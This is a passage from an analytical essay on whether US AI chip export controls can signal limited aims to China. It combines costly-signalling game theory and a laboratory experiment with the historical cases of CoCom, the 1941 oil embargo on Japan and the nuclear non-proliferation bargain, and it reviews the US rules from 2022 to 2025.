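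A small concession also has to be the right size, and the two sides may disagree about what that is. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is benign and offers a concession with stakes of 0.22, which lies inside the range of 0.20 to 0.25. If B wrongly believes that A puts the chance at 12%, B calculates the range as 0.24 to 0.32 and concludes that a hostile A could have made the same offer. The model assumes that both states know how much each trusts the other, which rules out this mistake. Real governments have to guess, and when trust is low, an error of two percentage points is enough to make an honest concession unconvincing.

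### Old chips and frontier chips

Relaxing controls on obsolete chips is a concession with a very low α. Even if A sought dominance, it would lose little and might gain, because its companies would earn money and B's chipmakers would lose customers. B should therefore learn almost nothing from the offer.

Frontier chips pose the opposite problem. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American chips have aided Chinese developers' efforts to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a US government that cared only about weapons would worry about where those models might end up. Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington's softer line on technology may trade a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

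B can learn about A's aims from a concession when A gives up something that only a dominance-seeking A would mind losing, such as a commercial lead in civilian industries. Danger alone doesn't make a concession informative. If selling a chip would strengthen B's missiles, the sale would also hurt an A with limited aims, so that loss wouldn't help B tell the two apart. A concession that helped B's economy a great deal and its armed forces very little would therefore be unusually informative, but one is hard to find because AI chips have both civilian and military uses.

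Allowing sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best, falls somewhere between the extremes. Washington eased its controls on the chip in January 2026 but capped the volume of sales. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* lists two more conditions, third-party testing in the United States before export and a 25% tariff on each shipment. The cap makes the sales safer for a government with limited aims to allow, but it also reduces what a government seeking dominance would give up. The tariff would raise money for either kind of government.

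Beijing could also attribute the change to pressure. Bresnick describes the administration as "spooked" by China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need. A government seeking dominance but short of rare earths might have sold the chips too. The sales count against the most extreme reading of American aims, because a government determined to hold China back whatever the consequences would have refused. They are much weaker evidence against the belief that Washington wants to stay ahead and will make tactical concessions to do so.

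More generally, deals of this sort can reveal little about a rival's aims. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) uses a formal model to show that a state which strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives hostile rivals a strong reason to cooperate. The state gets more cooperation in the short term but learns less from each instance. A state that reciprocates less strictly can place more trust in the concessions it receives, but it forgoes the cooperation that a hostile rival would have offered for a reward. The article illustrates this with British foreign policy before the First World War and draws lessons for relations between the United States and China. By this logic, the two countries could strictly exchange chips for minerals for years and remain about as unsure of each other's aims as before.

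Nobody can measure α for a real export rule, so the numerical range illustrates how the problem works but can't be used to set policy. In the model, both sides also move at once and have only two options each, while in practice A can adjust a chip rule by degrees and on its own. A concession also shows only the aims of the government that makes it, so it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a later government might act differently.

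### The case for assuming the worst

Some scholars think no concession can reliably show limited aims. Offensive realists hold that states have no higher authority to protect them and can never be confident of one another's intentions, so a prudent state must act as if its rivals were hostile. They argue that reassurance faces a "Goldilocks problem". When states are fearful, a meaningful concession is too dangerous even for a benign state to make, but when exploitation is difficult or unlikely, hostile states will also cooperate to hide their aims until a better opportunity comes. A signal would therefore almost never be both safe enough to send and costly enough to believe.

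Kydd's model includes both dangers but still leaves a range of concessions between them. A concession puts benign states at risk, as offensive realists argue, but it hurts hostile states more, because they also give up a chance to exploit the other side. Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational state could not ignore the evidence that such a concession provides.

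In practice, though, the argument depends on how deep the mistrust is. At t = 0.3, any stakes from 0.6 to 1.5 will separate the types, so a government could choose suitable stakes without much precision. At t = 0.02, the range is only 0.040 to 0.042. In that case, an offensive realist would be wrong to say that no such range exists, but a government that followed the realist's advice would lose very little.

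Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev pulled Soviet power back from Europe in a series of steps, often without waiting for anything in return, and deeply suspicious Western governments came to believe that Soviet aims had changed. This fits the idea that leaders can overcome severe mistrust by doing what an expansionist would not. But the Soviet Union was also growing weaker, which gave Western governments another reason to relax, and we can't tell from one case how much each reason mattered.

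### Testing the game on people

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people respond to concessions as the model predicts or assume the worst, as offensive realists would expect. They ran the game at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, over 18 sessions. Before each game, a computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile. Players learned their own type and the chance that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The computer also set α to one of six values between 0.2 and 2.

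The second round used the payoffs in the table above on a different scale. A player's favourite outcome paid $1, the next best $0.67, mutual defection $0.33, and cooperating with a defector nothing. Between the rounds, players guessed each other's type and stated how sure they were, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Their answers let the researchers compare how much a concession should reveal with how much people learned from it. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

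The results moved in the directions the model predicts. Both types made fewer concessions as the first-round stakes rose, but hostile players began to stop conceding at lower stakes. Benign players made less than 60% of the concessions when α was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. Players seemed to understand this, because cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after middling first-round stakes, when concessions were both fairly common and fairly credible.

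However, cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that two benign players will always end up cooperating. Averaged over the three levels of trust, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated at the most successful stakes (α = 0.6). Even with trust at two thirds, the highest rate was 54%.

Initial trust also mattered more than Kydd's conclusion suggests. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts that they always cooperate at two of the four values tested in that interval. This counts against the claim that benign states can reassure each other equally well however suspicious they are at first. Yoder and Haynes note that the result doesn't refute the model's logic, in which the separating range also shrinks as trust falls.

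Much of the shortfall came from benign players who wouldn't take the first step. When cooperating was the better choice, even given how other participants actually behaved, benign players defected 43.4% of the time. For example, with trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting. Some may have disliked risk, but the defectors also judged others less accurately. In situations where cooperating was the better choice, benign players who had cooperated raised their trust by 25 percentage points after seeing the other player cooperate, while those who had defected raised theirs by 19. The cooperators guessed the other player's type correctly 79% of the time, and the defectors 65%.

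Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do, but may describe how some leaders behave. Worst-case thinking was a trait of only some players in their experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the international system forces it on everyone. When pessimism kept a benign player from cooperating, cooperation became less rewarding for the others. If the same is true of governments, a state deciding on a concession needs to consider both whether its rival is benign and whether the rival's leaders can recognise a friendly act.

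Students playing for a dollar face very different decisions from officials dealing with weapons and chips. Yoder and Haynes suggest that officials may reason more carefully, in which case real concessions would work better than those in the laboratory. Other differences suggest that real concessions would work worse. The participants knew the exact odds that they faced a benign player, which no government knows. Yoder and Haynes also chose conditions that favoured cooperation, to give the model a fair chance. The lowest level of trust they tested was one third, at which the separating range is wide, from 0.67 to 2. They did not test the narrow range at a trust of 0.1, a level that may be closer to the position of two rival powers. Since people often failed to reassure each other when the range was wide, they would probably do worse when it was narrow.

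### Listeners who explain a signal away

In the model, a concession inside the separating range convinces everyone who sees it. An observer who had put the chance of benign aims at 5% should become as certain as one who had put it at 45%. But this assumes both observers agree on what the concession cost, and a suspicious observer can keep their beliefs by deciding that it cost nothing.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied how people respond to costly signals, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The results were consistent with motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting information that fits one's existing beliefs and finding fault with information that doesn't. The people most likely to change their minds in response to a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so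 the signals drove opinions further apart.

Two unbiased observers can respond differently to the same concession if one was more trusting to begin with. Suppose a benign state is four times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the state was benign should move to 80%, while one who thought there was a 10% chance should move only to 31%. So when a signal is only partly credible, some of the difference between trusting and suspicious people is reasonable. Bias would add to that difference by leading the suspicious observer to think a benign state was only slightly more likely than a hostile one to make the concession.

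The survey participants were members of the public judging an agreement with Iran, and Chinese officials judging American chip rules might respond differently. The officials would have intelligence and expert advice, though they could also use both to build a better case for what they already believed. The Purdue experiment offers some support for the wider pattern. In an abstract game unrelated to Iran or China, players who were too wary to cooperate also learned less from the cooperation of others.

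Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to reassure. The size of a concession therefore cannot be all that matters. If Washington made a real sacrifice by relaxing a control, Chinese officials who already thought American aims were limited might feel vindicated, while those who thought the aim was containment might call the move a trick or a sign of weakness. The effect on Chinese policy would depend on which group had more influence over it.

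## What do earlier embargoes show about limited restrictions?

In two earlier embargoes on rivals, the limits depended on more than what American leaders announced. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept military technology from the Soviet bloc while allowing a good deal of other trade, and allied governments did much to keep the embargo narrow. In July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt approved a partial restriction on oil for Japan, but licensing officials turned it into a complete ban.

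### CoCom's lists and exceptions

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO, and their delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) calls it a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

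In the 1950s, members embargoed the goods on one list, set quotas for those on a second, and only monitored sales of those on a third, the "watch list". A member could also request an exception to sell an embargoed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. By the 1970s, members were making thousands of these requests a year. Some exceptions were harmful mistakes. For example, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles.

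Mastanduno and other scholars distinguish between a strategic embargo, which denies a rival military capability, and economic warfare, which tries to weaken its whole economy. This is close to the distinction between a limited restriction and containment. The case for economic warfare is that trade makes an economy more efficient, which frees resources for arms. Lehmann (2009) quotes a typical statement of this view, that "trade enhances the military power of any country that engages in it". Anyone who fully accepts that argument has no reason to restrict only military goods. American officials alternated between the two approaches. When they felt most threatened, as after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they wanted to undermine the Soviet "war economy" and pressed their allies to lengthen the lists of restricted goods.

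The allies usually wanted shorter lists than Washington did, because they valued the trade more and often feared the Soviet Union less. When Washington embargoed more goods by itself, European and Japanese firms sold them to the Soviet Union instead. It could therefore have a short list that its allies would enforce or a longer one that they wouldn't. In the late 1950s and the 1960s it generally accepted the short list, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s as a narrow strategic embargo.

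US officials later became less patient. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Defense Department study, argued for controlling design and manufacturing know-how more than finished products. This made civilian and military uses harder to separate, since the same know-how served both. The report even favoured controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, because such computers improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

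Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that a small yard tends to grow. But it can also shrink, as it did when members cut the lists in 1954 and when Britain led a second relaxation in 1957. Both the growth and the shrinkage suggest that the embargo's scope depended heavily on how far the allies would go along with Washington.

A target could rely on this kind of limit more than on a promise, because an American president who wanted to widen the embargo needed the consent of governments that gained from keeping it narrow. But the target could learn little about American aims from the short lists, since a United States intent on economic warfare would have had to accept them too.

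CoCom's strongest limit was its scope. Its purpose was officially military, but Washington kept broadening it, and neither the lists nor the committee had an end date. The Soviet Union could see some of the rules. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that a British minister promised in June 1957 to print the lists in a trade journal. But the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told members that "details of the COCOM exceptions procedures are confidential". Soviet intelligence probably learned much of the rest, since by the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers hunting for Western technology.

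Two differences weaken the comparison with chips. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is a leading customer of most of the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it obtained. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but Lind and Mastanduno think Soviet inefficiency may have mattered more than the embargo. Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology, so an equally narrow embargo would probably give the United States less time.

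### Stricter rules for China

During the 1950s the allies embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, through a related committee called ChinCom. Diplomats called the gap the "China differential". Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, notes that the 1954 cuts greatly widened the gap because they shortened only the Soviet lists. The United States went further than its allies and embargoed all trade with China.

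The differential was hard to defend as a strategic embargo. If a machine was safe to sell to the Soviet Union, the stronger military power and China's ally at the time, it is hard to see why it was dangerous to sell to China. China had recently fought American troops in Korea, which gave Washington as much reason to punish China or keep it weak as to deny it particular weapons. A CIA document from 1957 lists seven allied governments that objected to the differential on principle.

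Britain had proposed in January 1956 to end the differential within a year, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. Washington agreed to review the list but told its embassies that its basic policy had not changed. Britain then increasingly used exceptions, which Lloyd said gave it "some latitude". In spring 1957, over 100 members of Parliament backed a motion deploring the harm to British exports, according to *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*. On 30 May, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc, and he expected most other member countries to follow.

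China had done nothing in particular to earn this concession. The rules included no condition that it could meet, and British exporters and politicians brought about the change for their own reasons. By the logic of costly signals, Beijing should have learned little about Britain's intentions from a concession that made Britain richer. It did learn that the allies would not keep up a broad embargo indefinitely. The American embargo remained, and American businesses that asked the government to reconsider it did not succeed, as Huang describes in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*.

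### How a partial oil restriction became total

In 1938 Japan got about 73% of its oil from the United States, according to an estimate cited in *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (Ahn, 2024). The first serious American limit, in July 1940, resembled today's performance thresholds. It required a licence for aviation fuel rated 87 octane or higher. American military aircraft used 100-octane fuel, and Japan could still buy anything rated 86 or below. Over the next half-year, Japan bought ordinary gasoline at five times its average 1939 rate. American officials also found that Japanese buyers were importing high-octane fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separating it in Japan.

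A year later Japan moved into southern Indochina, and Roosevelt decided to freeze Japanese assets in the United States, but he did not want to stop all the oil at once. On 24 July 1941 he told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that the United States had kept selling oil because a cutoff would have given Japan a reason or excuse to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (Welles, 1941) records that Roosevelt also offered to try to get the other powers to treat Indochina as neutral territory, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew.

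After the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed an export licence for the oil and a permit to pay for it with frozen dollars. A committee led by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, with officials from three departments, controlled the payments. On 31 July, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Sumner Welles proposed banning exports of oil that could be made into aviation fuel and limiting exports of other oil products to 1935–36 quantities. He added that the committee was holding Japanese applications "without action" and would later approve oil payments only in line with the new policy. Roosevelt wrote "OK" on the letter.

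The public announcement described the same partial limits, although the Nelson Evening Mail, a New Zealand newspaper, headlined its report *No Oil for Japan* (1941). The headline turned out to be right. *The Treasury Department to the Department of State* (1941) set out a written procedure of refusing payment for oil "except where an export license has been issued", but Acheson reported on 16 August that the committee was blocking payment even for licensed oil. Of $2.1 million in Japanese applications, only $180,000 worth had export licences, and that oil could not leave either.

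Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended the embargo. Irvine Anderson argued that bureaucratic confusion produced it against the president's wishes, and Jonathan Utley argued that Acheson imposed it on his own authority. Ahn argues that Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull tacitly approved it. Roosevelt had told his cabinet that he did not want to exempt oil from the freeze and that officials could change the policy from day to day without a new order. A State Department economist, George Luthringer, then drafted a schedule that began with a two-week halt to all trade, followed by two months of limited sales, but sales never resumed. When Nomura protested on 28 August, Roosevelt replied that Japan could still buy oil within its quota, but did nothing to make that happen.

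Ahn's account explains better than the older ones why nobody corrected the supposed mistake. Welles had told the president in writing that the committee was holding applications, and by late September the State Department was formally asking the British and Dutch to keep their own oil from Japan. Still, tacit approval is inferred from inaction, and a president who believed the quota was working would have given Nomura the same answer Roosevelt did. All three historians agree that the cabinet did not order a complete embargo in July.

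On paper, the restriction therefore limited only the quality and quantity of oil, but the actual limits depended on what a few officials did each week. Japan could read about its quota in the newspapers, but it could also see that no oil was arriving. Luthringer's schedule did include a time limit, but he advised against giving Japan any hint of the general policy, so the time limit could not reassure Tokyo. The terms for lifting the restriction were also unclear. Roosevelt had spoken to Nomura only of Indochina, while broader talks were already under way. The eventual terms, as the Star-Advertiser of Honolulu summarises them, required Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China as well.

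### Did the cutoff cause the war or set its date?

Japanese leaders treated the measure as a complete embargo. According to JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, many in the army came to fear that the country would run out of resources. In August, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe proposed a summit with Roosevelt. At a conference before the emperor on 6 September, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, warned that stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking "day by day" (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). The conference agreed that Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

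Nagano's reasoning fits the commitment problem, since Japan would grow weaker the longer it waited. American officials had foreseen the danger. Studies from the spring of 1941 estimated that Japan had enough oil for two years of war and would have to take the Dutch East Indies if its imports stopped.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) treats the cutoff as a major cause of the decision, concluding that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction dictated it. Some evidence about earlier planning supports this. In March 1941 the Japanese navy had only an "extremely rough" study of a war against the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, and Japanese planners had until then hoped to get oil from the Dutch East Indies peacefully.

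Ahn thinks Japan and the United States wanted incompatible orders in East Asia and that diplomacy could not have reconciled them. On this view, the oil cutoff mainly affected when they fought. Japan's leaders had approved the advance into southern Indochina on 2 July, over three weeks before the United States froze Japan's assets. In September, their minimum terms included an end to American and British interference in Japan's war in China. Washington was unwilling to accept that term, with or without an oil embargo.

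Japan's shrinking oil stocks explain the October deadline well, but not why the talks failed, since Japan could have had oil again by giving up its war in China. Without the cutoff, Japan would have lacked its most urgent reason to attack in 1941. It might have attacked later, or the war in Europe might have turned against Germany first and made an attack look hopeless. We can't tell from the documents which would have happened. Even if officials had honoured the quota that Roosevelt approved, Japan was at war and its stocks would still have shrunk, only more slowly.

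Chips differ from oil in ways that make the 1941 case less alarming. Oil is used up when a ship burns it, but a chip works for years, so a country that can't buy new chips falls behind but can keep operating. Japan could also hope to capture oilfields, whereas a country that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers to run it.

Chip controls do share the earlier embargoes' problem with licensing. Officials who review chip sales case by case can turn a partial restriction into a ban by leaving applications unanswered, without changing any published rule. A rival therefore has to count the chips that arrive to know how limited a restriction is. If Washington wanted Beijing to believe in a quota, it would have to make sure that its own officials approved enough sales to fill it.

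### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and in return receive help with civilian nuclear energy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) treats this exchange as a possible model for AI. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, and they think civilian help is an important reason that countries such as Egypt and Ukraine do not have them. Alliances with nuclear powers also reduced the demand for weapons. Critics argue that civilian help has spread some of the knowledge needed to make them.

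This bargain has the clearest conditions and the most clearly limited purpose of the cases here. A state knows which activity it must give up and what it should get in return, and it can see whether the promised help arrives. Access lasts as long as both sides keep to the deal, which raises the question of why a leader would keep sharing once it was safely ahead.

Stafford and Trager model a technology race in which the leader can compensate the laggard for not competing. If the leader pays in cash, the laggard falls further behind each year until it can no longer catch up. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap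 between the two is neither too small nor too large.

Chip sales would only partly fit this model. They would help a laggard keep up in AI, but the leader could end them at any time, and a laggard that had let its own chipmakers decline would have a weaker threat in response. Sharing knowledge of how to make chips would preserve the laggard's threat, so a fearful leader would hesitate to do so.

The nuclear bargain also relies on inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests would be harder to arrange for AI data centres. Under the treaty, states give up something specific in exchange for access, which the American chip rules don't ask of them.

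## What did "small yard, high fence" promise, and did the rules match it?

"Small yard, high fence" means restricting few technologies, but strictly. Under such a policy, China would lose access to a short list of items and could count on buying the rest. The phrase is older than the dispute with China, and American officials first used versions of it to describe plans to shorten export control lists.

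In May 1990, with communist governments falling across Eastern Europe, President George H. W. Bush asked the CoCom allies to replace their embargo list with a much smaller one. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1990) called this building "higher fences around fewer goods". The plan would remove 30 of 120 categories of industrial goods and substantially shrink another 13. The allies cut the list by a third that June and, according to a White House announcement, later agreed to halve what was left, leaving about a third of the original controls. Under the 1990 plan, countries that adopted safeguards against diversion, such as inspections, would also get easier access and begin moving off the list of embargoed destinations.

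Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defence secretary, revived the idea in April 2010. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), he said the government was approving well over 95% of applications to export to European Union and NATO countries, and complained that the paperwork distracted officials from the few dangerous cases. He wanted "higher walls" around fewer items, and each item moved to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive. On the same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative* gave the goal as "high walls around a smaller yard". Kevin Wolf, a Commerce Department official, soon credited Gates with the fence metaphor as well, in *Remarks to London Conference*.

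Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two think-tank researchers, applied the phrase "small yard, high fence" to China in 2018, in an essay that also appeared in Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. They offered it as an alternative to separating the American and Chinese technology industries, which they thought was the first Trump administration's goal.

By the time the Biden administration used the phrase, "smaller" had become "small". Anyone can check whether a yard is smaller by comparing the new control list with the old one, but "small" has no baseline. The administration used the phrase while it was adding controls.

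### Two speeches, seven months apart

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Special Competitive Studies Project summit on 16 September 2022 that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" (Sullivan, 2022). He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced processors and memory chips.

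The old aim limited the restrictions, since each new American chip would free an older one for sale, but the new aim sets no such limit. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) concluded that the new aim all but erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips and supercomputers, because the lead had become the goal whatever the chips were for. Sullivan also praised the restrictions on Russia for showing that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm.

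Sullivan (2023) struck a very different emphasis in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, delivered at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 27 April 2023. He said the United States was protecting its technology with "a small yard and high fence". He said the measures were not a "technology blockade" and concerned a "narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He also promised that the controls would "remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance".

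A week earlier, Yellen had said in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* that such security actions would be narrow in scope and were not meant to gain a competitive economic advantage. She said Washington would explain its reasons to other countries and listen to their concerns. But she also wanted tools that officials could adapt "when circumstances change", which left them free to widen the controls later.

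The speeches don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can restrict very few technologies and still want the largest possible lead in each. But computing is useful for almost everything, so restricting computing alone would hold back much of a rival's economy. Sullivan made a similar point in September, when he called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and said that leadership in each was a national security imperative.

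A Chinese official comparing the speeches had good reason to give more weight to the one from September. The Brookings denial would have been easy to make even if it were false, whereas in September Sullivan had admitted to an open-ended goal. But he was speaking at an American summit on technology competition and may have stated the goal more boldly than the administration would pursue it, so the rules are better evidence than either speech.

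### October 2022: chips, factories and machines

The first rules came three weeks after the September speech. Besides the limits on chip performance and data exchange, they covered supercomputers, chipmaking machines and the Chinese factories that might use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set three thresholds for factories:

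- processors with non-flat transistors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (the number is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer)
- working memory at 18 nanometres or below
- flash storage with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications to supply a Chinese-owned factory above any of these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while officials would review those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. The Bureau justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses.

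These rules carried out the new aim rather than closing a loophole, since there had been little to evade before them. *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a briefing for exporters by the law firm Covington, linked the rules to Sullivan's speech and described the administration's "new approach to technology containment". Covington had not studied American motives, but its wording suggests that Beijing was not alone in reading the rules broadly.

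The rules also required a licence to export anything that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking machines. So from the start, the United States was trying to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, make them, and build the equipment for making them.

### October 2023: weaker chips and more countries

Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by slowing the data exchange on its chips for China. A year later, the Bureau dropped its test of data-exchange speed and added a limit on "performance density", which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explained that the new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to do the work of one restricted chip.

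The strictest tier still covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and now also covered those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A new lower tier, described by Export Compliance Daily, covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. An exporter could notify the government of a sale in this tier and learn within 25 days whether it needed a licence.

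A 500-square-millimetre chip designed with a TPP of 4,000 would stay under the old limit, but its density of 8 puts it in the strictest tier. To escape both tiers, a company would have to spread the same performance over more than 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, so no practical design could use the loophole.

The new thresholds also brought general-purpose processors under the rules, because they applied to any chip containing a "digital processing unit", whether or not it was a GPU. A hypothetical server processor with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 1,500 square millimetres has a density of 2, so it falls into the lower tier even if the buyer would use it only for payroll. Chipmakers have been adding circuits for AI arithmetic to server processors, so more of these processors will be covered unless the Bureau raises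 the thresholds. The Bureau did exempt chips for consumer products, although exporters had to give notice before shipping a few of the most powerful gaming chips.

The list of affected countries grew too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), extended the presumption of denial to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Skadden, in *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023), counted about 40 countries besides China to which exports now needed licences. The Bureau intended to approve sales to most of the added countries and wanted the applications mainly to watch for smuggling.

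Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the 2023 changes closed loopholes and kept a "clear focus on military applications". The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it was acting to "expand the scope" of the 2022 rule. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Bureau could not close this loophole without covering more chips. It justified covering a lower tier of chips by saying that they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". That is the same purpose as in 2022, but it sets no obvious lower limit on which chips to control, since enough weak chips can do the work of a strong one. Raimondo also said that updates were likely "at least annually", so China could expect the threshold to keep changing.

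### December 2024: China's own chip industry

The next large revision dealt mainly with what China could make for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software, and put 140 more names on the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The restriction covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2024). The journal also described two new rules on machines and other goods made outside the United States.

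The memory control filled a gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's processors could still buy the memory that made them fast and pair it with its own processors. The Entity List additions are harder to describe as filling a gap. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), they fell largely on China's makers of chipmaking equipment. Some of the listed companies were suppliers or shell companies that might have passed goods to Huawei or to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. But a Chinese company that builds its own machines is doing without American products rather than evading an American rule.

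The official reasons reflected this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wanted to "impair the capability" of China and other countries of concern to produce advanced chips. Dorsey & Whitney, in *Export Controls Aimed at China* (2024), noted that the Bureau expressly intended to slow China's domestic production of both the chips and the equipment. MeriTalk quoted Raimondo as saying that no administration had been "tougher" in using export controls against China's military modernisation.

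A country could target a rival's factories because it wants dominance or because it fears the rival's weapons. The United States already had this target in 2022, when it required a licence for anything that would help China build chipmaking machines. The December rules had the same aim but covered many more companies and products.

### January 2025: a licence for most of the world

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt, and arms-embargoed countries such as China remained shut out. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, or about 49,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each. Small orders and data centres run by specially approved companies did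 not count towards this cap.

The framework would also require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Earlier rules had not controlled weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.

Part of the stated reason was the familiar concern that Chinese companies could get restricted chips through smugglers or rent them in third countries. A worldwide licence would have made both harder. But the administration also wanted the most capable AI systems to be developed in the United States and allied countries. Security checks on foreign data centres might have dealt with much of the smuggling and renting, so a cap on each country's total computing power makes more sense if Washington also wanted to influence where large AI systems would be built.

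At Brookings, Sullivan had said that the controls concerned "a small number of countries" and did not target emerging economies. The framework is very hard to reconcile with that statement, and is the clearest case in the period of the controls' aims expanding. It had little practical effect because the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

### How limited was the policy?

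The table scores the rules from October 2022 to January 2025 on the four ways of limiting a restriction.

| Kind of limit | Did officials state one? | Could China rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes, as measurable thresholds | Only until the next revision |
| Purpose | Yes, military use and human rights abuses | Hardly, since most rules applied to civilian buyers too |
| Duration | No | No |
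| Conditions for removal | Not for the thresholds, only for some listed companies | Only for those companies |

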